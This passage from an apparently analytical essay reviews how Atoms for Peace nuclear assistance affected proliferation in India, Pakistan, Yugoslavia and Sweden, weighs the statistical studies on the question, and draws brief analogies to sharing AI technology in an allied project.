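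Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that data at Trombay worried Canadian inspectors in June 1968 because it suggested that India was moving towards a nuclear device. Around the autumn of 1970, India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production, and Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned it directly not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. In 1972, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought that India could easily divert enough material for a first bomb and write it off as scrap or processing losses.

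The political decision seems to have come late. The historian George Perkovich, quoted by the National Security Archive, thinks support for building a device had firmed up by the end of 1971, work on the main components began in spring 1972, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. American analysts thought prestige was the strongest incentive, but they also pointed to domestic politics and India's rivalry with China and Pakistan.

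The US government did not detect India's decision to test a nuclear device. In August 1972 its intelligence agencies rated the chance that India had decided to test as "roughly even". The following spring the AEC's representative in India, John Pinajian, grew suspicious when the director of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre at Trombay turned down his requests to carry out an experiment there that the Indian authorities had already approved. Five months before the test, the US embassy reported that an early test had become less likely. An official review blamed the low priority policymakers gave the subject.

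### The quiet response

India's foreign secretary telephoned the US embassy to report the "peaceful nuclear explosion". He told the deputy chief of mission, David Schneider, that India was firmly committed to peaceful use and could not afford military uses anyway.

In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable of the same day, Schneider (1974) reviewed the record of the American heavy water. He concluded that if CIRUS was the source of the plutonium, the United States had a problem with the Indian government. But he did not think India had lied ("We find no dissimulation here"), because Gandhi had said publicly a year earlier that her government was studying nuclear explosives for peaceful uses.

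The next day, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wrote to Washington from the Middle East that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction" (Kissinger 1974). He thought a campaign would antagonise India without any benefit and have little effect on other countries' programmes. He told officials to answer questions in a low key and volunteer nothing. On 21 May, the US representative at the disarmament talks in Geneva read out a few sentences, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, that restated American opposition to proliferation without criticising India.

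The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156*, written in August 1974, argued against staying silent about India's test because other potential nuclear states were watching. The United States had warned India against such a test, and saying nothing now would undermine a principle that it wanted every recipient to accept. Even so, the paper proposed waiting until the United States had obtained assurances about Tarapur, the power station it had helped India to build. Kissinger was probably right that protest would not reverse the test, but the paper's argument seems stronger, because if a supplier does not defend a condition after a breach, the next recipient has little reason to take it seriously.

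Kissinger blamed Canada, telling the press that the plutonium had come from a Canadian reactor without proper safeguards, not from an American one. He did not mention that the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, a fact that Canadian officials publicized.

### What the suppliers changed

Canada ended nuclear trade with India. Canadian engineers also worried about the reputation of their CANDU power reactors, which India was building too. These reactors use heavy water and can be refuelled without shutting down, and the embassy in Ottawa reported fears that the design would become known as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit". France's atomic energy commission sent India a telegram of congratulations while the foreign ministry began to renegotiate contracts, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. The Soviet Union did not criticise the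 test and replaced some of what Canada had withdrawn, though it required safeguards.

In 1975 the main nuclear exporters began meeting in London, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They included France, which had not signed the NPT, and the Soviet Union. Their 1978 guidelines directly addressed the Indian case by requiring recipients to promise not to use supplies for any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, and to accept safeguards on everything on an agreed list, which included heavy water. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines were not a treaty, and each government applied them through its own laws.

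The United States went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Earlier agreements had required safeguards only on what a recipient received. The act required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear activities under safeguards, known as full-scope safeguards, before they could buy American reactors or fuel. This condition also applied to existing customers, which led to a long dispute over fuel for Tarapur. The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a whole did not adopt it until 1992.

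Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, thinks that Congress would not have passed the act without CIRUS and the discovery of a secret American role in supplying the heavy water. The role was hardly secret, since a press release was planned in 1956, and within three months of the test the AEC's own staff called it widely known. But because of the heavy water, Washington could not treat the affair as Canada's problem.

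The new rules did not stop CIRUS, which ran until 2010 apart from a closure for repairs. Rajaraman estimates that by 2008 it had made 342 of the 779 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium produced by India's two production reactors. The other reactor, Dhruva, was a 100-megawatt reactor of similar type that India started in 1985, although vibrations kept it from full power until 1988. India had developed Dhruva itself, so no supplier had any claim on its plutonium. Dhruva is the clearest sign of what India had learned from running CIRUS, and suppliers could not withdraw that knowledge.

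The rules also did not bind everyone. An article in Foreign Policy calculated that in 1985 India was running its uninspected reactors with 293 tonnes more heavy water than it could legally have had for them. The article concluded that India had either diverted water from inspected supplies or imported it secretly, probably from China. Both governments denied this.

### What India could have done alone

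India's programme was under way well before Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. In 1944 Bhabha asked a trust founded by his uncle's family to pay for a physics institute, which opened the following year. He became chairman of an atomic energy research committee in 1946 and of India's Atomic Energy Commission in 1948, under a law that made the work secret and gave the state ownership of uranium. Jawaharlal Nehru, soon to be India's first prime minister, said in January 1947 that atomic energy might serve war or peace and that India would develop it "to the fullest". A telegram to the State Department (1950) reported that India seemed to be planning close atomic cooperation with another country, apparently France, and India and France signed an agreement in 1951. Sarkar argues that India's leaders bought from many suppliers so that none could limit their freedom of action.

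India had not built a reactor by 1953, and a large one was the hardest thing for it to produce alone. Even with 25 years of experience on CIRUS, it did not start up its own large reactor, Dhruva, until 1985. Without a foreign reactor, a test in 1974 looks very unlikely. France is the most plausible alternative supplier to Canada. It built a heavy-water reactor for Israel a few years after Canada's agreement with India, and later offered India power reactors without safeguards. India turned that offer down because the United States offered a better loan for Tarapur.

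The American heavy water was easier to replace. India began making its own in 1962, at a plant that later usually produced 10 to 12 tonnes a year. If the plant had worked that well from the start, India could have filled CIRUS by about 1964. A US refusal to supply heavy water might then have delayed plutonium production by up to four years. It need not have delayed the test, because the device used little more than a year's output of plutonium and the political decision did not come until the early 1970s.

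The mistake most clearly attributable to Atoms for Peace was therefore selling India heavy water without requiring inspection of CIRUS and its plutonium. The United States could have asked for this because India needed heavy water between 1956 and 1962 and could not make it. Bhabha would have objected, as he did to the IAEA's safeguards in the year of the sale, and he might have tried Norway, which also sold heavy water. But when India ran short again in the 1970s, it accepted safeguards on Soviet supplies. Inspection might not have prevented a determined government from building a bomb, but India would have had to break an explicit commitment to do so, rather than argue about the meaning of "peaceful".

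Canada contributed more than the United States, giving India the reactor under an aid scheme that predated Eisenhower's speech. It could have done so without the speech, although the American programme made such gifts seem normal and supplied what this reactor needed to run. India itself decided to test, and even then it had not settled how it would use the plutonium. A month after the explosion, the CIA's *Prospects for an Indian Nuclear Force* (1974) found that India was considering military uses but had not firmly committed to a weapons programme. India did not test again until 1998.

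## What Pakistan's weapons programme took from civilian help

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India's second series of tests. Like India, it had a heavy-water reactor from Canada, and the United States had helped it build a research reactor. But nobody has shown that material from either reactor went into a Pakistani bomb. Pakistan enriched the uranium for its first weapons in centrifuges based on designs that a Pakistani engineer had taken from a European company. Civilian help mostly gave the weapons programme trained people and the institutions where they worked.

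### Ten trained people

In 1953–54 Pakistan's six universities awarded 107 master's degrees in science and no doctorates. The government nevertheless announced an atomic research programme in October 1954 and signed a cooperation agreement with the United States on 11 August 1955 (Mian 2009, *Fevered with Dreams of the Future*). That year Maurice Kilbridge, a Harvard adviser to Pakistan's economic planners, studied nuclear power and found little economic case for large plants. He thought that probably no more than ten people in the country had extensive training in nuclear technology.

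The government set up the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission anyway, in March 1956. NTI's *Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission (PAEC)* describes it as devoted at first only to peaceful uses. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, says Pakistan founded the commission to take part in Atoms for Peace. Little happened until 1960, when Ishrat Usmani, a civil servant with a doctorate in physics from London, became chairman.

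Usmani described his appointment in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Ishrat Husain Usmani* (1986). General Ayub Khan, who had taken power in 1958, asked him whether he had read Eisenhower's speech and told him to go to the United States and find out what it was about. As Usmani remembered it, Eisenhower promised electricity that would cost more to meter than to generate, and a $300,000 grant towards a research reactor for any friendly country.

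Neither promise was in the speech. Strauss made the remark about meters in 1954, and the offer of a grant came in 1955. Usmani had merged several American statements into one. His main point is still believable, because Eisenhower did speak of electricity for power-starved countries and Pakistan was short of fuel. Usmani told Ayub Khan that an atomic programme made sense only if it concentrated on electric power. He also hoped that reactors would turn sea water into fresh water for Pakistan's deserts.

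### Who trained them

Usmani's closest ally was Abdus Salam, a physicist in London who advised Ayub Khan and later won a Nobel Prize. According to *Pakistan's nuclear Taj Mahal* (Leslie, 2015), the two men put training ahead of reactors. Pakistan had sent about 30 of its best physics graduates to Britain and the United States for doctorates in the 1950s, but too many had chosen subjects of little use to a reactor programme and then taken jobs abroad. Hymans argued that cooperation can set a weapons programme back through this kind of loss.

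Practical courses suited the commission better. Fifteen Pakistanis took the nuclear engineering course at Argonne, where they learned to run reactors. By Leslie's count, the commission had placed 70 people in American government laboratories by 1961 and another 70 at sites such as Harwell in Britain and Chalk River in Canada. Mian gives a total of 144 for the same year, but that includes people who had already finished their training. *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says that Usmani sent "hundreds", without giving a year.

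Ten Pakistanis went to Oak Ridge for advanced training, but security rules kept them out of much of the site.

Pakistan soon began to train its own specialists. In 1969 the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology (PINSTECH) opened a reactor school with a 16-month course. The students had plenty of lectures but little laboratory work, so the IAEA paid for Malcolm Scott, a lecturer from the University of Birmingham, to spend a year setting up practical classes there. During the 1970s PINSTECH had 350 scientists in training. By then, foreign governments could no longer have cut off Pakistan's supply of trained people by closing their own courses.

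### Two reactors under inspection

The commission first wanted a heavy-water reactor like one at Argonne. The United States was reluctant to sell Pakistan such a reactor because the plutonium it would make had military uses, although the US was supplying heavy water for India's CIRUS reactor in the same years. Pakistan had to settle for PARR-1, a 5-megawatt research reactor that sits in a pool of ordinary water. It became the centrepiece of PINSTECH, near the new capital, Islamabad, and started up on 22 December 1965. The United States then paid the $350,000 it had promised, about 5 per cent of the institute's $6.6 million cost.

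The fuel was more sensitive than the reactor. IAEA's *The Texts of the Instruments Connected with the Agency's Assistance to Pakistan* (1962) provided for about 5,775 grams of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, which is weapons grade. At the listed price it cost about $71,000. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn's *US to give uranium for Pindi reactor* (2013), a reprint of an old news report, says Washington donated some of it.

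The contract makes it possible to check how much this fuel could have contributed to a bomb:

- **Uranium.** Ninety per cent of 5,775 grams is about 5.2 kilograms of U-235, roughly a fifth of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA assumes for one bomb.
- **Plutonium.** The other 10 per cent, nearly 0.6 kilograms, was almost all U-238. Even if every atom of it had turned into plutonium, the result would have been less than a tenth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes.

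The IAEA's *Texte des instruments relatifs à l'aide de l'Agence au Pakistan* (1968) records a second American fuel contract, which added to the total. Pakistan could also have made more plutonium by putting natural uranium into the reactor, but it had to tell the IAEA before it used a significant amount. It had promised that neither the reactor, the fuel nor anything produced from them would "further any military purpose", and had agreed to inspection. Like India's heavy water contract, the promise did not mention explosives, but inspectors could at least check whether fuel was missing.

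The Karachi power reactor, which opened in November 1972, could have made far more plutonium than CIRUS. It could generate 137 megawatts of electricity. Nuclear power stations turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so it could produce roughly ten times as much heat as CIRUS. Usmani negotiated the purchase with Lorne Gray, head of Canada's state reactor company. He preferred the Canadian design because it used natural uranium, which Pakistan had.

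Pakistan's commission hoped to use plutonium from its Karachi reactor, according to NTI's *Pakistan Nuclear Overview*, but the reactor was under safeguards, and the export controls that followed India's 1974 test delayed the work. To get good bomb material, the operators would have had to take fuel out early, in view of inspectors, and send it to a reprocessing plant that Pakistan did not have. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states that the reactor was soon producing weapons-grade plutonium, but at most that describes the plutonium inside the fuel.

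France agreed to sell Pakistan a large reprocessing plant but never completed it. Even a finished plant might have been of limited use for weapons. In an interview with Wahab (2010), the metallurgist A. Q. Khan recalled warning Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader from 1971 to 1977, that French engineers would staff the plant and the IAEA would supervise it constantly. PINSTECH built a small pilot plant with help from Belgian and French companies. This plant could separate enough plutonium for two or three bombs a year, but Pakistan had no uninspected reactor to supply the used fuel until it commissioned one at Khushab in 1998.

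### From the IAEA to the bomb

Munir Ahmad Khan, who was not related to A. Q. Khan, studied in Illinois, trained at Argonne and became head of reactor engineering at the IAEA in Vienna. Dawn's *Bhutto's Summit with Scientists*, an extract from a book by Farhatullah Babar, describes how he moved from that job to Pakistan's weapons programme. Babar was information director at the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission under Munir Khan and clearly admires him, so the extract may give Khan too much credit.

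In December 1965 Bhutto, then foreign minister, arranged for the engineer Munir Khan to meet President Ayub Khan in London. Munir Khan urged the president to invest in reprocessing. Ayub Khan refused, saying that Pakistan could rely on China's nuclear protection if it needed to. The PARR-1 reactor started up the same month, and Pakistan had well over a hundred people with foreign training. But Mian finds no focused weapons programme under the military government, which seems to have been content with its American alliance and American conventional arms.

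The war of 1971 changed this. India's army defeated Pakistan in two weeks, and East Pakistan, with more than half the country's people, became Bangladesh. Bhutto took power, and in January 1972 he gathered the country's leading scientists in Multan and asked them to build a bomb within three years. Some of them shouted that they could do it. Usmani told the meeting that Pakistan had neither metallurgists nor a steel industry, and Bhutto replaced him on the spot with Munir Khan. Usmani later called the meeting "a carnival show" and said Bhutto had already decided to remove him.

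This decision came more than two years before India's 1974 test, so the test cannot have caused it. The defeat explains the timing much better. But the rivalry with India predated the defeat. Bhutto had said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get their own, and at Multan he asked the scientists whether they could meet India's nuclear challenge. The test showed he had been right to worry and made the work more urgent.

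Munir Khan gave a different account in a 1987 interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Munir Khan* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting). He complained that Pakistan had suffered for India's explosion. France dropped the reprocessing plant, Canada cut off supplies for Karachi in December 1976, and Pakistan concluded that it had to be self-sufficient. He insisted that Pakistan had no interest in a bomb, but his own commission had carried out a "cold test", which sets off a nuclear device without its nuclear material, in March 1983, and Bhutto had asked for the bomb before any supplier withdrew. The cut-off may explain why Pakistan wanted to make its own reactor fuel, but not why it wanted weapons. Munir Khan conceded that the restrictions slowed the programme.

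### The centrifuge route

A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules containing U-238 drift towards the wall, so the gas nearer the centre becomes a little richer in U-235. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so an enrichment plant passes it through thousands of them in turn. A centrifuge plant is easier to hide than the gaseous-diffusion plants the United States built, and it uses far less electricity.

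Usmani told his interviewer in 1986 that only diffusion, the older method, could produce pure U-235, and that a diffusion plant would need as much electricity as all of Pakistan could generate. By then Pakistan had been running centrifuges for several years.

Pakistan's centrifuge designs came from URENCO, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich fuel for power stations. A. Q. Khan had worked for part of the group in the Netherlands for about four years. Around 1975 he returned to Pakistan with the designs, knowing which companies sold the parts. The following year he took charge of a laboratory at Kahuta. According to NTI, he got round export controls by ordering individual components rather than complete machines. Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant by the early 1980s, and Khan later said that the country could have assembled a bomb by 1984.

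China also helped Pakistan, including with warhead designs and some highly enriched uranium, according to NTI. If early Pakistani bombs contained any imported material, it is therefore much more likely to have come from China than from PARR-1 or Karachi. Pervez Hoodbhoy, a Pakistani physicist, says in Peace Magazine's *Pakistan's Bomb* that the bomb's basic design was also Chinese.

Atoms for Peace helped to create the commission that built most of Pakistan's bombs. The common claim that its reactors supplied the material for them is wrong. Hoodbhoy credits the commission, rather than A. Q. Khan, with most of the work on the bomb. Riazuddin, who led the group that calculated the bomb's design, wrote that by the time Munir Khan retired, the commission had every key element in place except enrichment. Even the enrichment project was first led by a man who had told the Multan meeting that PINSTECH's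 people could build a bomb if asked. PINSTECH also trained many of the staff for the country's other nuclear plants.

Quwa's *Pulse Check Season 1, Episode 7* presents the view of Mansoor Ahmed, who has written a history of the programme. He sees the programme as a long home-grown scientific effort and objects to accounts that reduce it to illicit buying. His account fits the commission's work better than it fits Kahuta, which depended on stolen designs and foreign parts. Usmani similarly said that someone with the drawings of a Boeing still could not build the aircraft. The stolen designs were useful to Pakistan because it had engineers who could work from them.

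Weiss is therefore probably right that Atoms for Peace accelerated proliferation in Pakistan's case, but nobody can say by how many years. Britain and Canada also trained many Pakistanis of the same generation, and A. Q. Khan trained in Europe. Without the American courses, Pakistan would still have had the centrifuge designs, but fewer skilled people for the rest of the programme.

### Equipment and knowledge

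The two Canadian reactors differed most in their terms of supply. Nobody inspected CIRUS, whereas the IAEA inspected Karachi. Those inspections closed off Pakistan's easiest source of plutonium. The country's bomb-makers had to find material elsewhere, but they still built a bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because Karachi was a power station and Pakistan lacked a large reprocessing plant, but it suggests that a supplier can keep some control over equipment if it settles the terms before delivery.

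Inspectors could not do the same for knowledge. India had used what it learned on CIRUS to build its own reactor, Dhruva. In Pakistan, Bhutto turned a civilian commission towards weapons by changing its chairman, and the countries that had trained its staff had no say in the decision.

But general training worked slowly. Even with the centrifuge designs and Chinese help, eleven years passed between the Multan meeting and the first cold test. The designs saved Pakistan much more time than any single course could have, because they solved a specific problem that had taken European engineers years. A supplier should therefore guard detailed designs for the dangerous step much more closely than general training.

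In an allied AI project, model weights and training methods would be most like the centrifuge drawings, and courses for foreign engineers would be most like the training at Argonne. Refusing to run the courses would not protect the weights. URENCO had not offered Pakistan its designs but lost them through someone who worked there.

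## Did sharing make states want nuclear weapons more or less?

India and Pakistan both received civilian help and built nuclear weapons. Dozens of other countries signed the same kind of agreement with the United States, sent people to the same courses and ran similar small reactors, but most of them never tried to build a bomb. To find out what effect help usually had, political scientists have compared countries that received more and less of it over about half a century.

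Nuclear help could have made a country more able to build a weapon, more likely to start a weapons programme, or more likely to finish one it had started. These effects need not occur together. A country might learn to separate plutonium but also come to rely so heavily on imported fuel that its leaders decide a bomb is not worth the risk. The effect on starting a programme matters most for the AI proposals, which rest on the assumption that a country with the benefits will feel less need for a frontier AI programme of its own.

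### The forecasts of 1963

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he took this from a secret study that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had given him a month earlier. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many more could follow soon after, because the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five.

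Four countries had nuclear weapons when Kennedy spoke, so McNamara's list implied that twelve would have them by 1973. Only China and Israel had joined by then, for a total of six. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them, and the other four countries on the list never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which McNamara did not name, also built nuclear weapons. Today nine countries have them.

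After India's test, forecasters again overestimated how many states would acquire nuclear weapons. American intelligence had expected at most one new nuclear state between 1966 and 1976, but a year after the test the CIA listed ten candidates. Only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have acquired weapons since.

These forecasts assumed that countries would build the bomb once they could. They were roughly right about which countries would be able to, since about two dozen still keep some of the necessary capability as a hedge, but wrong about which would want to.

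That does not show that sharing made countries want the bomb less. Asterisk gives most of the credit to American and Soviet protection of allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing norm against acquiring nuclear weapons. Dalton (2026) also credits alliances, international institutions and American law, and notes that Washington often worked with Moscow. The alarming forecasts may have helped prevent proliferation by giving governments a reason to adopt these policies. Kennedy's figure could therefore have been a fair estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted against it.

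The restraint may not last either. CNAS (2026), a research institute in Washington, calls the record so far relatively successful but sees new reasons to doubt that it will continue. It examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential nuclear states. A foreword to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) also warns that several trends are reviving the possibility of more nuclear-armed states.

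### What the agreements predict

The main evidence that sharing did harm is still the link Fuhrmann found between weapons programmes and cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. The link was strongest for countries that faced security threats.

Fuhrmann argues that nuclear help makes a bomb cheaper to build, which matters only to a government that has a reason to want one. He concludes that every form of nuclear help carries some risk of spreading nuclear weapons.

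One weakness is that a signed agreement doesn't show that help was delivered. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, Fuhrmann separated the agreements by type and found that those on nuclear energy were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons. But Nicholas Miller points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than twenty of the countries that signed such agreements never began to build a power reactor. Some of these countries had received other help, but for some of them the agreement may be better evidence of interest in nuclear technology than of help received.

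Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) studied only sensitive nuclear assistance, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, and found that it was an important factor in which countries acquired weapons. His leading example in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) is Israel. France gave Israel sensitive help from 1959 to 1965, and experts widely believe that Israel had built its first weapon by 1967.

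Fuhrmann and Kroenig give suppliers very different advice. If Kroenig is right that the danger comes mainly from sensitive help, a supplier can offer training and research reactors fairly safely as long as it keeps back the plants that make weapon material. If Fuhrmann is right that ordinary help is dangerous too, Eisenhower's division between what he offered and what he kept back gave much less protection than it seemed to. Kroenig and three other scholars replied to Fuhrmann in 2010 in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an exchange of letters in the journal *International Security*.

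Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 article, *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, linked proliferation to the IAEA's own technical cooperation on the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. This result is awkward for the IAEA because it also carries out inspections. The result is closer to Kroenig's position than to Fuhrmann's, because fuel-cycle work includes the steps nearest to making weapon material.

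Other researchers have found no evidence of this harm. Philipp Bleek estimated the chance that a country would take each step towards a bomb in a given year if it had not already done so. Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that Bleek's models supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig, and that in some of them countries with more civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that an unmeasured factor was responsible. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result but took it more seriously. He thinks many countries were too poorly organised to use the help they received.

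Studies on such similar subjects can disagree this much because few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about which ones did. A 2016 review by Mark Bell counted more than thirty factors that at least one study had found to predict proliferation. With so few cases, some of these findings are probably due to chance.

### Countries that already wanted a bomb

The main difficulty, which a larger sample would not solve, is that a government that already wants a bomb has good reasons to ask for civilian help. It needs engineers and reactors, and a civilian programme gives it an excuse for acquiring them. Recipients would therefore start more weapons programmes than other countries even if help never made any government want a bomb. Suppliers can bias the comparison in the opposite direction by refusing to help countries they distrust.

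The table below uses invented figures to show both errors. Of its 100 countries, 20 are interested in nuclear weapons before anyone offers help. Each cell gives the number of countries that start a weapons programme.

| Group | Help has no effect, and interested countries seek it | Help doubles the risk, and suppliers avoid interested countries |
|---|---|---|
| Interested, helped | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
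| Interested, not helped | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Not interested, helped | 1 of 20 (5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Not interested, not helped | 3 of 60 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| **All helped** | **9 of 36 (25%)** | **8 of 64 (13%)** |
| **All not helped** | **5 of 64 (8%)** | **5 of 36 (14%)** |

In the middle column, help has no effect on whether a country starts a programme. Helped countries still start programmes three times as often as the rest, because most of the interested countries receive help. In the right-hand column, help doubles the risk that a country starts a programme. But suppliers turn away most of the interested countries, so helped countries appear slightly less likely to start one than the rest.

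A researcher who had the data for the first four rows could get the right answer by comparing interested countries with each other. But governments usually hide their interest, so researchers mostly see only the last two rows.

In Sweden and France, the civilian programme followed from an interest in weapons. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for weapons, with electricity as the main aim and plutonium as a by-product. France chose a type of power reactor that would also make good plutonium for bombs. Researchers try to guard against this reverse causation by measuring civilian activity a year before a weapons programme starts, but that doesn't help much if the government has already been considering a bomb for ten years.

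The effect of sharing is also hard to measure because suppliers choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) argues that states give civilian nuclear help mainly to allies and to the enemies of their enemies, and finds very little sign that worries about proliferation guide them. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier is likely to feel threatened and may want a bomb for that reason, which would make help look more dangerous than it is. An ally under American protection has less need of a bomb, which would make help look safer than it is.

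His finding about security threats therefore does not settle the question. Comparing only threatened countries removes some of the differences between them, but the countries most determined to get a bomb may also ask for the most help. Fuhrmann's account of costs is still plausible. Pakistan's leaders wanted a bomb because of India, and they could order one in 1972 partly because they already had a nuclear commission to give the order to. The statistics do not show how often that happened elsewhere.

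### Power stations and weapons programmes

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries building or running nuclear power stations were more likely to seek weapons. A power station shows much more clearly than an agreement that a country has gone beyond mere interest. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation per country per year. The last column below multiplies his rates by the number of observations.

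| Situation | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a year | Programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

The result depends on when an energy programme is said to begin. Countries with a running reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme, but countries that had at least begun construction were two and a half times as likely. Both comparisons involve only fifteen weapons programme starts. If Miller leaves out Iran, whose power reactor project was suspended when its weapons work began, the difference for countries that had at least begun construction shrinks and is no longer close to statistical significance.

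Richer and more industrialised countries are more likely to build power stations and more able to build bombs. When Miller allowed for income and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 1.4 times as high for countries with a reactor running or under construction. If the chance without a reactor is 0.20 per cent a year, that would raise it to about 0.28 per cent, or from about 6 per cent to about 8 per cent over thirty years. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven. In seven of Miller's nine main models, energy programmes were linked to fewer weapons programmes, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine.

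He admits that any effect would be hard to detect with so few cases. His figures are good evidence that power stations do not commonly lead to bombs, but they cannot rule out a modest increase in risk.

The history is more persuasive than the models. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited power reactors without pursuing nuclear weapons. Seventeen other countries pursued weapons after 1954, but only five of them had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a reactor running. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

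Energy programmes did not clearly help countries with weapons programmes to acquire weapons. Four of the nine that had energy programmes succeeded, compared with three of the eight that did not. North Korea is hard to classify because a foreign consortium briefly began building power reactors there. If it is counted as having had an energy programme, the rates become five in ten and two in seven, which looks like a large advantage for countries with energy programmes. With Bleek's list of weapons programmes, the gap nearly disappears or reverses.

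Miller's results and Fuhrmann's can both be right, because Miller deliberately left out the research reactors and training that made up most of Atoms for Peace in the 1950s.

### Yugoslavia

Hymans thinks this smaller kind of help could even make a country less able to build a bomb. He chose Yugoslavia as a difficult test of his argument because it was stable and fairly industrialised, it received generous help before suppliers imposed many controls, and its leader, Josip Broz Tito, wanted a large nuclear programme that might include weapons.

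Yugoslavia set up three nuclear institutes between 1947 and 1950, before Eisenhower's speech. It was communist but independent of Moscow, so both sides in the Cold War competed to help it. In 1956 the Soviet Union agreed to build a 6.5-megawatt heavy-water reactor at Vinča, near Belgrade. In 1960 the United States offered a smaller reactor and $150,000 worth of equipment for a laboratory to extract plutonium from used fuel. Norwegian engineers began teaching the extraction process in 1962, and in 1966 the staff at Vinča separated their first small quantities of plutonium. By then, American officials had listed Yugoslavia among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to.

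But the programme was losing its scientists. About 440 went abroad for specialised training in the 1950s. Most came back, but many of the most talented stayed in the West. Jovan Jovanovich, a physicist who left Vinča in 1955, noticed that those who did return seldom got leading jobs. By 1961, six of the seven men who had led the institutes in their first decade had resigned, and four of the six had left the country.

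Foreign contacts also protected critics. Ivan Supek, who founded the Zagreb institute, did not want his scientists to work on a bomb and steered them towards theoretical physics. He used his international reputation to make himself hard to remove. He lost the directorship in 1958 but campaigned against the government's nuclear plans from a federal council until 1962.

Dragoslav Popović's career shows how the same training can look dangerous or harmless. While working in Norway, he published a measurement of how readily U-235 atoms split, a subject the nuclear powers had kept secret. He then turned down a permanent job there and returned to Vinča. In 1961 he became the IAEA's director of safeguards and helped persuade Yugoslavia to accept inspection, although his earlier moves look like the start of a weapons career.

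At a meeting a few weeks after India's nuclear test in 1974, Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb. Ivo Slaus, who attended as acting head of the Zagreb institute, thought Tito was probably bluffing. Within a month, Slaus had left for a research post in Washington. The project made almost no progress before Tito died in 1980, and it ended in 1987.

Hymans blames bad management for most of this failure and says that Atoms for Peace made it worse. His claim about Atoms for Peace is convincing for the 1950s, when the government strictly controlled emigration and a foreign scholarship was one of the few ways out. It is less convincing for the largest wave of departures, which came after Yugoslavia opened its borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966. Atoms for Peace caused neither change, though foreign contacts made it easier for scientists to find work abroad.

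Hymans also expects the effect to be weak in very large countries such as India, which can lose many scientists and still have enough. Pakistan lost graduates too, but it trained replacements itself.

Nuclear help did not make Tito want a bomb less, since he ordered work on one after two decades of receiving that help. It did affect what his scientists were willing and able to do. An AI coalition could likewise weaken a rival programme by hiring its best engineers, but this would not persuade the government to give up the programme. It would also take away people the country needs for its hospitals and schools.

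### Why a recipient might lose interest

Civilian nuclear work could create demand for weapons. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has pointed out that a nuclear establishment may lobby for a bomb because the bomb would bring it money and prestige. Miller argues that large energy programmes also create pressure against building weapons, in two ways.

Sharing can make a country want weapons less by giving it something to lose. In Sweden, the best-documented example, the government had planned to get weapons out of its energy programme, but that programme became an obstacle. Its power reactors used American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. Sweden also needed a reprocessing plant, which a programme of its size could not justify on civilian grounds until about 1975. By 1963 Swedish officials had concluded that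 light-water reactors made more financial sense. Those reactors needed enriched fuel from the United States, which came with inspections, and they produced plutonium less suited to bombs. The historian Thomas Jonter thinks this dependence gave Washington leverage, although it was not the only reason Sweden stopped.

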